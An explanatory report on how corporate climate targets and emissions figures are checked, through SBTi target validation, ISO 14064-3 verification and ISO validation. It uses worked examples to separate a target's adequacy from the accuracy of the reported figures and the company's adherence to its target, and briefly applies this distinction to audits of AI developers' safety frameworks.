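# Target validation and progress assurance in corporate climate claims, and what AI safety framework audits lack

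## Two questions about a corporate climate claim

A corporate climate target is a company's public promise, usually voluntary, to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a stated amount by a stated year. The company picks the number, counts its own emissions every year and publishes the result, so investors, customers or regulators who want to rely on the claim have reason to want an outsider's opinion of it.

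Outside organizations assess corporate climate claims in two different ways. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity that environmental groups and business networks helped build, judges whether a company's proposed target cuts emissions deeply enough under the SBTi's published rules. By July 2026, it had validated more than 2,600 net-zero targets under its previous net-zero standard, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2026). Accountants and specialist verification firms judge whether the emissions a company has reported are correct. A company can pass either check without undergoing the other.

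The two questions about a corporate climate claim are whether the target is enough and whether the figures are right. Most people ultimately want to know whether the company did what it promised, and the answer depends on the figures.

### What the claim contains

A typical claim is, "We will cut emissions 42% by 2030 and are on track." Rexford Industrial, a Californian warehouse owner, makes a similar promise in *Timeline of Rexford's sustainability goals*. It aims to cut emissions from its operations 42% from 2022 levels by 2030, and SBTi validated the target in 2023. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a fictional manufacturer that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and aims to emit 58,000 tonnes in 2030.

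The one-line version leaves out many of the details that identify a target. In CDP's *Technical note science based targets*, written for companies that report through the non-profit's disclosure system, these details include the scopes the target covers, its base year, target year, value and type. A target can be absolute (fewer tonnes in total) or intensity-based (fewer tonnes per unit of output). The type matters because a growing company can meet an intensity target while its emissions rise.

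Behind all of these details is the GHG inventory, a company's account of its greenhouse gas emissions for one year. The usual rules for compiling one are in *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* from the GHG Protocol, a partnership that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development launched in 1998. (The partnership is now merging its corporate standards into a Version 3.0, which it expects to deliver in parts, according to the GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026).) Companies mostly calculate their emissions and seldom measure them at the chimney. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula:

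emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential

For a delivery van, the activity data are the litres of diesel it burned, the emission factor is the weight of gas released per litre, and the global warming potential converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect over 100 years. The company repeats this calculation for every source and for seven gases or groups of gases. The inventory is therefore an estimate, and it can be wrong if the fuel records are inaccurate, the emission factor is poorly chosen, or the company omits a source such as a boiler.

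The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from operations the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from producing the materials it buys to the use of the products it sells. A complete inventory includes all three scopes, but a target may not. Rexford's 42% target applies to scopes 1 and 2. If a carmaker's target covered the same scopes, it would exclude emissions from the petrol its cars burn. This is why the SBTi requires companies to include scope 3 in their targets once it exceeds a certain share of total emissions.

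The base year is the year against which a company measures both its target and its progress. Changing it changes what the company has promised, even if the percentage stays the same. The manufacturer has ten years to make its 42% reduction, or 4.2 percentage points a year, while Rexford, starting from 2022, has eight years and needs 5.25 points a year to make the same reduction.

A company must also sometimes recalculate its base-year emissions. Suppose the manufacturer sells a foundry that accounted for 20,000 of its 2020 tonnes. The manufacturer's total drops at once, taking it nearly halfway to its goal, although the foundry burns as much fuel as before under its new owner. The GHG Protocol therefore requires the manufacturer to subtract the foundry's emissions from the 2020 figure too. The base falls to 80,000 tonnes, and a 42% cut now means reaching 46,400. The manufacturer does not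 adjust the base after a slump in orders, because emissions really did fall, even if nobody at the company did anything to cause it.

Only significant changes trigger a recalculation. The company sets the threshold for significance, though the SBTi requires it to be 5% or less. An outside verifier confirms that the company kept to its threshold, but someone else is responsible for judging whether the threshold was a good one. The same division of labour recurs at a much larger scale.

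The remaining part of the claim, "on track", is the loosest. Its natural reading is that emissions are no higher than a straight line from the base year to the target year. The last equation in the SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V1.3.1 Method Appendix* (2026) gives the value on that line for any year. The manufacturer's value for 2025 is 79,000 tonnes, so at 77,000 it could fairly call itself on track. But "on track" is also a forecast, and checking the 2025 figure can't establish what emissions will be in 2030. For example, the manufacturer may have made its cheapest cuts first, leaving more expensive ones for later.

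### Adequacy, accuracy and adherence

In this report, adequacy is whether a target, if fully carried out, would be enough for its stated purpose. Accuracy is whether what the company reports about itself is free of material error. Adherence is whether the company did what its target says it would do.

A hypothetical rival of the same size also emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020, but it promises a cut of only 10%, to 90,000 tonnes in 2030. It keeps excellent records, pays an independent firm to examine them every year, and gets the strongest available conclusion each time. Nobody has ever examined the manufacturer's figures. In 2030 both companies announce that they have hit their targets.

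The SBTi sets a minimum annual cut of 4.2% of base-year emissions for scopes 1 and 2, or 42% over ten years. The manufacturer's target equals that minimum. The rival's target of 1% a year is less than a quarter of it.

| Question | Manufacturer (42% target, figures unchecked) | Rival (10% target, figures assured) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: does the target meet the SBTi's minimum? | Yes | No |
| Accuracy: are the reported emissions right? | Unknown | Yes |
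| Adherence: did the company reach its own target? | Unknown, though it reports 58,000 tonnes | Yes, at 90,000 tonnes |

The rival has a spotless record but has done very little. Better auditors would not change this, because nothing they examine shows whether 10% was a sensible target. The GHG Protocol designed its standard to be "program or policy neutral", and its accuracy principle concerns whether a company's figures are systematically above or below its actual emissions, so a company can satisfy it perfectly while its emissions double.

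Having the auditors examine the target itself doesn't help much either. They may well do so, since the *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), from the board that writes international auditing and assurance standards (the IAASB), counts a company's goals and targets among the matters a sustainability report can cover. The rival would get independent confirmation that it has described its target properly, but the target would still be 10%.

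The manufacturer has the opposite problem. If its staff overlooked the gas boilers at a plant that opened in 2027, and those boilers emitted 12,000 tonnes in 2030, the true total for 2030 is 70,000 tonnes and the cut is 30%. The company has then missed its target, even though it sincerely announced success. An error in the 2020 figure does similar damage. If the real figure for 2020 was 90,000 tonnes, then 58,000 in 2030 is a cut of about 36%. If both years are understated by the same proportion, such as a tenth, the percentage cut is still correct, though the tonnes are not. A finding on adherence is only as reliable as the figures for both years, so accuracy has to be checked first.

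The manufacturer missed its target but still cut 30,000 tonnes, compared with the rival's 10,000. Ranking the two by promises kept would put the rival first, so a company that knows it will be ranked this way has a reason to promise less.

Adequacy is harder to define than the other two, because somebody has to choose the standard. Climate Leaders, a former voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), used a different standard from the SBTi's. The EPA's *Guidance on Setting a GHG Reduction Goal* required a company's goal to be "aggressive" compared with the projected performance of its sector. If a sector's emissions were expected to grow, a modest cut might have passed. The EPA judged separately whether the company had met its goal, by comparing emissions in the goal year with emissions in the base year. It set no requirements for the years in between, so a company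 partway through had no official status as on or off track.

The standards for judging a target also change. The SBTi (2026) announced in April that it had eased the yearly reduction rates it requires of companies with recent base years, while keeping the 4.2% floor and leaving already validated targets in force. Some targets that would have failed in March could therefore pass in May, even if no company's emissions had changed. Whether a target is judged "adequate" always depends on which rules are applied and when, but this does not make the judgement arbitrary. The SBTi argued that the old rates had become prohibitive for companies that started late.

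The distinction matters for companies that develop advanced AI systems, because they too set their own commitments and report on them. Several have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks the developer will test for, at which thresholds it will act, and what safeguards it will use. A developer that promises little in its framework and does all of it is in the rival's position. An auditor who confirms that this developer followed its framework has checked adherence, and perhaps accuracy, but not adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep the danger acceptably low if everyone followed it fully. Emissions can be measured in tonnes, but the risks of an AI model have no common unit, so adequacy is probably harder to judge for AI frameworks and easier to leave out of an audit.

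### What checkers mean by their words

Every check needs criteria, which are the rules or benchmarks the checker judges against. The SBTi's minimum rate is a criterion for the manufacturer's target, and the GHG Protocol's accounting rules are criteria for its inventory. Under the international assurance standard ISSA 5000, a company may write some or all of the criteria for its own report, as the IAASB explains, but the practitioner must first decide whether they are suitable. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines suitable criteria as those that lead to information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and does not list ambition as a requirement.

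An error is material if its size or kind would change a user's decision. Omitting 12,000 tonnes makes the manufacturer appear to have kept a promise it broke, so that error is material on any view. Losing a fuel receipt that accounts for 40 tonnes almost certainly is not. The GHG Protocol warns against using materiality as a reason to skip small sources, partly because a company would have to calculate a source's emissions to know they were small, which is most of the work of reporting them.

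Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether reported information meets stated criteria. In reasonable assurance, the higher of its two levels, the practitioner gives a positive opinion that the information is correct in all material respects, as in an audit of financial statements. This opinion is still not certain, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. In limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a material error.

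The gap between limited and reasonable assurance can be wide or narrow. According to the IAASB, limited assurance ranges from just above the point where it clearly adds to users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two companies can therefore both print "independently assured" in their reports after very different amounts of checking. The rival has reasonable assurance, which gives the strongest conclusion available.

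"Validation" is the word most likely to mislead, because it has two meanings in this field. The SBTi's *Key Terms* defines "Target Validation" as the process of assessing whether a company conforms to the SBTi's criteria for targets. It separately defines plain "validation", using the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as confirming that something is plausible for a specific intended use. The companion term, "verification", means confirming that a statement is true. For emissions, that means checking that a statement about a past year is materially correct.

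The two kinds of validation can give opposite results. An ISO validator checks whether the assumptions, methods and limits behind a statement about the future are reasonable. The rival's forecast of 90,000 tonnes might pass easily, because a 10% cut in ten years is easy to believe. The manufacturer's forecast of 58,000 tonnes could be questioned much harder about when its electric furnaces will arrive and who will supply the power. Under the SBTi's criteria, the results are reversed. It is safest to call the SBTi's check "target validation" and the other "ISO validation", and to find out which one took place whenever a company reports only that something was "validated".

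## How the SBTi validates a target

Most applicants for target validation still use the first generation of the SBTi's criteria. The Near-Term Criteria cover targets five to ten years away, and version 1 of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard adds a long-term target for 2050 or earlier. In 2026 the SBTi published Version 2.0 of the standard, which adds progress to the assessment. Companies can still submit targets under the old rules until January 31, 2028, according to the SBTi's page *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard*.

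### Who decides and who pays

The SBTi writes the criteria, and a company it owns, SBTi Services Limited, applies them. The SBTi's *Validation services* describes the company as a separate legal entity that works independently of the standard-setter. Since October 2024, the company has run the online portal that every applicant must use, according to a guide for Japanese companies by Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2026). Under draft SBTi terms of reference, a Validation Council oversees the validators, including any questions about their impartiality. The council, however, takes its authority from the SBTi's trustees, and its chair reports to the SBTi's chief executive.

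Applicants pay for validation. The SBTi's *FAQs* list validation fees as one of three sources of income, alongside core funding and money for specific projects, and say the fees recover the cost of the service. SBTi Services passes any profit to its parent charity, according to its *SBTi Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024). The standard-setter therefore has some financial interest in attracting applicants, and companies are more likely to apply if they expect to pass. This is a reason to look closely when a rule gets easier, though it doesn't show that fees have influenced any rule.

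The validator, SBTi Services, has also begun selling advice. The SBTi (2026) announced in July that SBTi Services would assess how ready companies with validated targets are for Version 2.0. For a fixed fee based on the company's size, an analyst writes a report and discusses it on a 30-minute call, according to SBTi Services' *Readiness Assessment Service*. The company can then submit its new target to SBTi Services for validation.

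### From registration to publication

A company starts by registering in the portal, where SBTi Services decides whether it is eligible and which rules apply. Oil and gas companies can't currently have targets validated. Small companies have a simpler route that doesn't require a near-term scope 3 target, but it is open only to those that emit less than 10,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 and meet further size and sector criteria. The fictional manufacturer, which emits 100,000 tonnes, has to take the standard route.

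The company can then publicly commit to setting a target, though this step is optional. The SBTi publishes the commitment on its Target Dashboard, the online list of participating companies, and normally allows 24 months for the company to submit a target. During that time nobody has assessed the target, which may not exist yet. The SBTi doesn't let companies use its logo based on a commitment alone, although it made an exception for members of its Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign, which ran from 2019 to 2021. A company with only a commitment could still truthfully advertise that it appears on the SBTi's website, and many customers would probably assume that someone had examined its plans.

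Until January 2023, the SBTi deleted the names of companies that missed the deadline, as it acknowledged in a reply to critics (SBTi, 2023). It now marks these companies "Commitment removed", so the failure stays visible.

To submit a target, a company needs a GHG inventory for its base year and for a recent year. The base year can't be earlier than 2015 and should represent normal business. A year with a merger or a pandemic shutdown is a poor choice, because unusually high or low emissions would distort every later comparison.

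Under the SBTi (2024) near-term criteria, a company may leave out at most 5% of its combined scope 1 and 2 emissions, counting omissions from the inventory and the target together. The manufacturer could therefore omit 5,000 tonnes in total. It must estimate whatever it omits, and the SBTi does not accept missing data as an excuse.

Reviewers reject inventories that don't follow the GHG Protocol, but they don't establish that the figures are true. Cochrane (2026) explains in *A beginner's guide to target validation* that SBTi Services assesses the targets. Independent third parties can verify the emissions data before submission, but this is optional. An overstated base year, which can turn an announced 42% cut into a real cut of 36%, could therefore pass. Cochrane, who works at SBTi Services, calls validation a "limited-assurance decision process", but the conclusion is about whether the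 target meets the criteria and gives no assurance on the emissions data.

The SBTi (2021) corporate manual assigned each application to a lead reviewer, who did the desk review, wrote the report and dealt with the company, and a second expert, who acted as peer reviewer. Neither role involved visiting a factory. Cochrane reports that validation now takes an average of 47 days from start to result, less than half as long as in June 2024. SBTi Services has introduced a 30-day schedule to shorten it further.

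If the target meets the criteria, the company has six months to publish it on the dashboard. After that, the target must normally go through approval again. The dashboard entry gives the target's full wording, scopes, base year, target year, percentage and a temperature classification such as 1.5°C. If the target fails, SBTi Services explains why and invites the company to resubmit. The SBTi has told applicants that it sends rejections by private email and does not make them public.

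The dashboard therefore lists only successes, so an outsider can't calculate how many targets fail or how much a company had to improve its target before passing. If nearly every applicant eventually passes, reviewers might be pushing weak targets up to the minimum, which would be a good result, or the minimum might be easy to meet. The published entries would look the same in both cases.

### How 4.2% a year becomes 42%

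A company can set its scope 1 and 2 target with a method specific to its sector or with the Absolute Contraction Approach. Four out of five companies with approved targets have used absolute contraction, which requires every company to cut its total emissions at the same minimum rate, whatever it makes. The rate is 4.2% a year for scopes 1 and 2, and Japan's Ministry of the Environment still gave that figure in June 2026. For a company whose base year is 2020, the rule is:

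highest allowed emissions = base-year emissions × (1 − 0.042 × years since the base year)

For the manufacturer, the bracketed term equals 0.79 after five years and 0.58 after ten, which gives 79,000 tonnes in 2025 on its straight-line path and its 2030 target of 58,000 tonnes.

The 4.2% is a share of base-year emissions, so the manufacturer must cut its emissions by another 4,200 tonnes every year. If it misread the rule and cut 4.2% from the previous year's total each time, the yearly reductions would shrink as its emissions fell, and it would emit about 65,100 tonnes in 2030, 7,100 more than its target.

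The rate of 4.2 percentage points a year is steeper than a straight line to net zero would require. The SBTi defines net zero for scope 1 as a 90% cut by 2050, with permanent removals neutralizing the rest. Spread evenly over the 30 years from 2020, that cut would be 3 points a year, so the higher rate has companies make more of the cuts early. The resulting 42% cut by 2030 is close to the 43% cut in global emissions by 2030 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) associates with limiting warming to 1.5°C, cited in Trellis' *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026).

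Absolute contraction therefore requires each company to cut its emissions by roughly the percentage the world needs on average. This is simple and hard to manipulate, but its fairness depends on the assumption that every company should make the average cut. An aluminium smelter and a law firm face the same minimum, although the law firm may be able to meet most of it by changing its electricity contract. A shrinking company meets part of its target by producing less, while a fast-growing one has to cut its emissions per product much further. If the companies that find 42% impossible never apply, and the rest do exactly the minimum, the world will fall short of the cut it needs.

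The SBTi lets a company replace its scope 2 emissions target with a promise to buy at least 80% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2025 and 100% by 2030.

### The 2026 change for later starters

Until April 2026, a company using absolute contraction with a base year after 2020 still had to cut emissions 42% by 2030, so a later base year meant steeper annual cuts. Rexford's target of 42% between 2022 and 2030 is exactly this minimum. A company had to cut 8.4 percentage points a year with a 2025 base year, and 10.5 points a year with a 2026 base year. The SBTi (2026) concluded in its method appendix that these rates far exceeded what was technically feasible or what net zero by 2050 required.

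The new formula spreads the remaining cut over the years that remain:

yearly rate = total cut needed for net zero ÷ years from the most recent inventory to the net-zero year

For scope 1, the total cut is 90% by 2050. For a company starting from 2025, that is 3.6% a year over 25 years, which the SBTi raises to its minimum of 4.2%. For scope 2, the total cut is 100% by 2040, assuming the world's power supply will be free of emissions by then. From 2025, that is 6.67% a year over 15 years. A company that combines both scopes gets a rate in between, depending on how much of its total emissions comes from electricity.

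Suppose the manufacturer had never set a target, still emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025, and applied in May 2026 with 2025 as its base year. The change would have had this effect on its target for 2030:

| Source of the 100,000 tonnes | Minimum cut by 2030, old rule | Minimum cut by 2030, new rule | Allowed in 2030, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scope 1 | 42% | 21% | 79,000 tonnes |
| Half scope 1, half scope 2 | 42% | 25.7% | about 74,300 tonnes |
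| All scope 2 | 42% | 33.3% | about 66,700 tonnes |

Anthesis' *Navigating the SBTi's Revised Minimum Ambition*, a consultancy's guide to the change, gives the same figures for scopes 1 and 2 alone. It reports that the minimum for scope 3 fell from 25% to 15% over these five years.

Companies must still reach net zero by 2050, so the SBTi maintains that the ambition is unchanged. But everything they emit before then also enters the atmosphere. If all the manufacturer's emissions are in scope 1 and it follows the minimum line each year, it emits 437,000 tonnes from 2026 to 2030 under the new rule, compared with 374,000 under the old one. In its appendix, the SBTi relies on the 2040 date for scope 2 to prevent higher cumulative emissions. That date can't offset the extra 63,000 tonnes here, because the manufacturer has no scope 2 emissions to cut faster.

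A decent practical argument for the change is that it could keep more companies in the SBTi process. Erin Williamson, of the consultancy Trio, told Trellis that five to ten of her clients had recently abandoned the process because the required cuts were too steep. A company that leaves has no validated target, and it might well cut more under a 21% target than under none. But this doesn't show that 21% is enough. Pierre-Victor Morales-Aubry, of the Carbon Trust, told Trellis that a "1.5-degree-aligned" target implies warming will stay within 1.5°C if everyone sets and meets such targets, which he said "might no longer be true."

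The new method took effect on April 14, but the SBTi did not announce it publicly until April 29. In the announcement, the SBTi said it had treated the change as an "urgent revision" because of how the old method would have affected companies setting targets from 2026. The version history in its *Corporate Net Zero Standard version 2* lists the same change as "non-substantive", although it halved the required cut for a new applicant with only scope 1 emissions.

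The change also gave companies much more to gain from their choice of base year. Suppose that the manufacturer's emissions, all in scope 1, grew from 100,000 tonnes in 2020 to 110,000 in 2025. As a first-time applicant, it can choose either year, though the SBTi encourages it to use the most recent one. With a 2020 base year, it must cut emissions by 42%, to 58,000 tonnes, by 2030. With a 2025 base year, it must cut them by 21%, to 86,900 tonnes, which is 28,900 tonnes more. Under the old rule, the difference would have been only 5,800 tonnes, because the required cut was 42% for either base year. A company that already has a validated target has less freedom, since it must justify a new base year with evidence when it resubmits.

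### Emissions in the supply chain

The criteria are looser for scope 3, where most companies have most of their emissions. A company needs a scope 3 target only if these emissions are at least 40% of its total. The target must then cover at least 67% of them. An absolute target must cut the covered emissions by at least 2.5% a year, which corresponds to limiting warming to "well below 2°C" rather than 1.5°C.

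Suppose the manufacturer's suppliers and customers emitted another 150,000 tonnes in 2020. Scope 3 is then 60% of its total, so it needs a scope 3 target. It can meet the criteria by choosing categories that add up to 100,500 tonnes and promising to cut those emissions 25% by 2030. The cut would be about 25,100 tonnes, less than 17% of its scope 3 emissions. The remaining third of scope 3 could grow without affecting the target.

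Other kinds of scope 3 target don't require a company to promise a cut in total emissions. A company can set a target for emissions per unit of product, which can allow total emissions to increase, according to the SBTi's version history. It can also promise to get suppliers to set science-based targets within five years. The suppliers' targets must meet the SBTi's criteria, but the SBTi only recommends that suppliers have them validated, so the company could fulfil its own validated target with supplier targets that no outsider has assessed.

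A further problem is that many companies estimate scope 3 emissions by multiplying what they spend on a product by an average emission factor. NewClimate Institute (2025), a climate research organization, points out that this method can't register a switch to cleaner suppliers and shows a reduction only when the company spends less. If the manufacturer replaces its steel with a low-carbon version that costs 20% more, its calculated emissions from steel go up by 20%. A company that switched to better data partway through would have to recalculate its base year, and suppliers often don't have detailed figures from that far back. A company could therefore have a target that meets every criterion but be unable to tell whether its efforts are reducing emissions.

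In its 2023 reply, the SBTi explained that it doesn't give scope 3 targets a temperature classification because the emissions and the methods vary too much. According to the same reply, scope 3 makes up more than 75% of companies' emissions. The "1.5°C" next to a typical company's name on the dashboard therefore describes its target for less than a quarter of its emissions, which readers are unlikely to guess.

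The entry also doesn't include a plan for reaching the target. According to Net Zero Tracker, the clothing retailer H&M has backed its target of a 56% cut by 2030 with a commitment to use 100% renewable energy across its supply chain. That includes the factories that make its clothes. Under the first-generation criteria, H&M would get no credit over a competitor that adopted the same target without any plan for its suppliers' energy. Frederic Hans of NewClimate, writing for Net Zero Tracker, criticizes the old net-zero standard for leaving open how companies would carry out their long-term pledges.

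### What the five-year review tested

In 2019, the SBTi introduced a mandatory review of validated targets every five years, and the first companies had to complete it in 2025. The review tests whether a target still meets the latest criteria, not whether the company is making progress towards it. For example, a company with a scope 1 and 2 target aligned with "well below 2°C" has to replace it with one aligned with 1.5°C. If the target still meets the criteria, the company can keep it.

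Suppose the manufacturer reached its review in 2025 with emissions of 95,000 tonnes. It had cut emissions by only 5% in five years and was 16,000 tonnes above the line. Its target was still a 42% cut by 2030, which was still the minimum, so the target passed. The review included no finding on whether the company was likely to meet the target.

The SBTi uses recent emissions when a company submits a new target, and the result is a little perverse. Suppose two companies each emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020, all in scope 1, and each had a target to cut emissions 42% by 2030. By 2025, one has cut its emissions to 60,000 tonnes, while the other still emits 95,000. Both then resubmit under the April 2026 method, keeping the same base and target years.

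For the company at 60,000 tonnes, the formula requires cuts of 3.6% a year from its current level, or 18% over five years. Its new target must therefore be 49,200 tonnes, which is 50.8% below 2020, so its old 42% target is no longer enough. For the company at 95,000 tonnes, the same steps give 77,900 tonnes, but the 4.2% minimum overrides this and keeps its target at 58,000. The successful company therefore needs a stricter target, while the company that is far behind can resubmit its existing one. There is a reason to ask more of a company that has shown it can cut quickly, and the slower company does have to make up for lost time. But the procedure never produces a statement that a company is behind.

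The timetable is also lenient. The review begins at the end of the month five years after the company last published a validated target, and a company that needs a new one then has 12 months to submit it, according to the SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026). A target that no longer meets the criteria can therefore stand for six years, or longer if the SBTi grants an extension. Since a revision in August 2026, the SBTi has assessed a company's status only at the 12-month deadline and no longer changes it earlier. Just over 300 of the more than 11,600 companies with validated targets had a review due by the end of 2026.

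Apart from this review, the company has to publish its emissions and its progress every year. It can do so in an annual report, through CDP or on its own website. The near-term criteria don't require anyone to check what it publishes. A validated company therefore reports on its own adherence, using figures whose accuracy may never have had an outside examination. (Whether such companies have in fact cut their emissions is a separate question, which needs data on targets that have ended.)

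### NewClimate's criticism and the SBTi's reply

In 2023, NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch assessed the climate strategies of 24 companies and found that some with SBTi-validated targets had plans of "low integrity". The SBTi published a technical reply explaining why its results differed, without discussing any company by name.

One explanation was that NewClimate had judged some older targets by the newer 1.5°C standard. When the SBTi began in 2015, the best available emissions pathways aimed at 2°C. It started validating 1.5°C targets in 2019 and made 1.5°C the minimum for most new targets in July 2022. The targets' age is a reasonable defence of the reviewers, who could only apply the criteria in force at the time, but a weaker defence of the targets themselves, because a cut that met the older criteria could still be too small for 1.5°C.

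The organizations also used different benchmarks for scope 3. NewClimate generally compared targets for all three scopes with a 1.5°C pathway. Where it had no suitable benchmark for a sector, it used the global cut of about 43% in greenhouse gases between 2019 and 2030. The SBTi accepted the lower "well below 2°C" rate, coverage of two-thirds of scope 3, and targets that didn't measure emissions. It argued that scope 3 accounting was new and uncertain, and that the looser rules let companies concentrate on the largest sources first. This argument has some merit, because a company has little control over how its customers use a product. The difficulty is a reason to expect less of companies, but a target that is fair to them can still be too weak to limit warming to 1.5°C.

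A company that uses carbon offsets pays for reductions elsewhere and subtracts them from its own total. The SBTi said its critics had misread its rules, which don't let companies use offsets to meet their reduction targets. It attributed the confusion to its guidance for farming and forestry, which counts carbon that plants and soil absorb within a company's own supply chain. The near-term criteria support the SBTi on offsets, since they exclude carbon credits from progress towards a target.

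The SBTi's broadest argument was that its reviewers see far more than the public does. NewClimate worked only from what companies had published, while applicants give the SBTi commercially sensitive information that it can't release. The reviewers may therefore have had good reasons for approving a target that looked weak from outside. But outsiders can't examine those reasons or compare the approved targets with the rejected ones. The additional information also comes from the applicant, and nobody independent has tested its emissions data unless the company chose to pay for verification.

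## How ISO 14064-3 checks past emissions and forecasts

A company that pays for verification can hire a firm that follows ISO 14064-3, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for checking statements about greenhouse gases. The current edition dates from 2019. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Greenhouse gases* (2019), a draft national standard, reproduces the English text.

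The standard covers verification and ISO validation. Verification also tests whether the statement conforms to the criteria. The manufacturer's claim that it emitted 77,000 tonnes in 2025 needs verification, while its forecast of 58,000 tonnes in 2030 needs ISO validation. The 2006 edition described the two processes in parallel. The 2019 edition gives each its own chapter because they are "significantly different", according to ISO's *Greenhouse gases* (2019).

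### How a verification runs

The verifier and the client first agree on which sites, gases and sources the work will cover, the period, the criteria and the level of assurance. They can't change the level of assurance partway through. A verifier with a good reason to change it has to start a new verification, and a lack of evidence isn't a good reason. The intended users, the people who will rely on the statement, set the materiality threshold. If they haven't specified one, the verifier sets it and tells the client.

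The verifier then studies the company's operations and data systems to work out how its total could be wrong. Possible causes include deliberate misstatement, untrained staff and the omission of a large source. The verifier uses this assessment to write two plans. The company sees the verification plan, which covers the scope and schedule. It should not see the evidence-gathering plan, presumably because it could then tidy up only the records the verifier intends to check.

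Suppose the verifier is checking the manufacturer's figure of 58,000 tonnes for 2030, which omits the 12,000 tonnes from the gas boilers at its newest plant. Retracing, which follows a number in the inventory back to a meter reading or a fuel bill, would not reveal the omission because the inventory has no number for the boilers. Tracing follows primary records forward to the inventory, so a verifier who started with the plant's gas bills would find no matching entry.

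A visit to the plant would be more direct. For reasonable assurance, the standard calls for a site visit in a first verification, and again when the company adds a site with material emissions. The verifier can decide against a visit but must justify the decision and record it. For limited assurance, the only visit the standard specifically calls for is to the site that adds up the company's figures. The verifier chooses any others according to the risks, and could easily miss the boilers.

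If the verifier finds the errors, the company can correct its statement to 70,000 tonnes before the verifier issues an opinion. The opinion doesn't have to mention corrected errors, so readers can't tell how accurate the first draft was.

Before the verifier issues the opinion, a competent person from outside the team must review the work, including whether the evidence supports the proposed conclusion. If new facts later cast doubt on the opinion, the verifier has to inform the company, the client and any programme the company reports to. Telling anyone else is optional, so an investor who relied on the original opinion might never hear that it was wrong.

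### Principles, and an odd rule about base years

Under the standard's principles, the checker must be impartial, rely on sufficient evidence, present the findings fairly and document the basis for them. Fair presentation includes reporting unresolved disagreements within the team.

Under the fifth principle, conservativeness, the checker should prefer the more cautious of two options that are about equally complete and accurate. For a company trying to meet a target, the standard's guidance treats the higher emissions figure as cautious, which makes sense because it makes the target harder to reach. But the guidance also treats the higher figure as cautious for a base year, where it makes the target easier to reach.

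Suppose the manufacturer has two equally good estimates of its 2020 emissions, 100,000 and 102,000 tonnes. With a 42% cut, the higher, supposedly conservative estimate allows it 59,160 tonnes in 2030 instead of 58,000, an extra 1,160 tonnes. For projects that sell emission reductions, the same guidance treats a lower baseline as cautious, and the same reasoning seems to apply to corporate targets. The harm is limited because accuracy and completeness take priority, but a verifier who followed the guidance would make the company's target slightly easier to meet.

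### Opinions and agreed-upon procedures

A verification or an ISO validation can end in one of four ways. For a verification, the conditions are roughly these:

| Outcome | When the verifier uses it |
|---|---|
| Unmodified opinion | Sufficient evidence supports the material emissions, and the company applied the criteria properly |
| Modified opinion | The statement as a whole has no material misstatement, but the company departed from the criteria or the verifier couldn't examine something |
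| Adverse opinion | The evidence is insufficient or unsuitable, the company misapplied the criteria to material emissions, or the verifier can't tell whether controls they meant to rely on work |
| No opinion | The verifier couldn't get enough evidence, and undetected errors could be both material and widespread |

When evidence is insufficient, the verifier has some discretion to issue either an adverse opinion or none. A modified opinion must describe the problem before giving the conclusion, which makes the problem hard to miss. What one programme calls an "unmodified" opinion, others call "unqualified", "positive" or "satisfactory".

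The rival could receive an unmodified opinion on its 90,000 tonnes. "Satisfactory" would then refer to its emissions accounting, but a customer might reasonably think it referred to its climate record.

Some clients don't need an opinion. In agreed-upon procedures, the intended users choose specific tests, and the verifier carries them out and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. Suppose a bank has lent the manufacturer money for electric furnaces and wants to know whether any of the invoices are dated after 2027. The verifier can report that none in the agreed sample are, but under the standard shouldn't write that "nothing came to my attention", which would sound like a limited-assurance conclusion. In the standard's example about gas records, the verifier reports a difference of 34.5 cubic metres between the invoices and the company's spreadsheet, and it would be unacceptable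 to write that the two figures were approximately equal.

This can be a useful way to check whether a company kept a narrow promise, because the question is precise and the answer includes every exception, even those the company has since fixed. But the bank is responsible for asking the right questions. If it didn't ask whether the furnaces were running, the verifier has no duty to find out. The method is available only for verification, so a bank can't use it to have a forecast checked.

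### What ISO validation asks about a forecast

The rival can't submit its 10% target on its own for ISO validation, because a target is a promise and the validator needs a statement about the future whose assumptions and methods it can examine.

Suppose the rival forecasts that its emissions will fall from 100,000 tonnes to 90,000 in 2030 because it will replace its oldest boilers while production stays flat. The validator examines the data on past fuel use, the efficiency claimed for the new boilers and the emission factors. They also make their own estimate, or a range, to compare with the rival's forecast.

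The validator must then identify assumptions that could easily change and assess whether a change would be material. Flat production may be one. If output grew by 5% and emissions grew with it, the total would be 94,500 tonnes, and nearly half of the promised cut would disappear. But if the rival's factories are already at capacity and it has no plans to expand, the assumption is reasonable and the forecast could get an unmodified opinion.

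The same company would fail target validation, because its forecast is 32,000 tonnes above what the SBTi's minimum allows. Both results would be correct, since the ISO validator checked only whether the forecast was reasonable. A company could therefore get a favourable ISO opinion more easily by forecasting only small emissions cuts.

An ISO validator assesses whether a forecast is likely to come true only if the agreed scope includes that assessment. Two companies may therefore both have "validated" forecasts even though the validator assessed likelihood for only one of them. Whatever the scope, the validator's opinion must warn that actual results may differ from the forecast.

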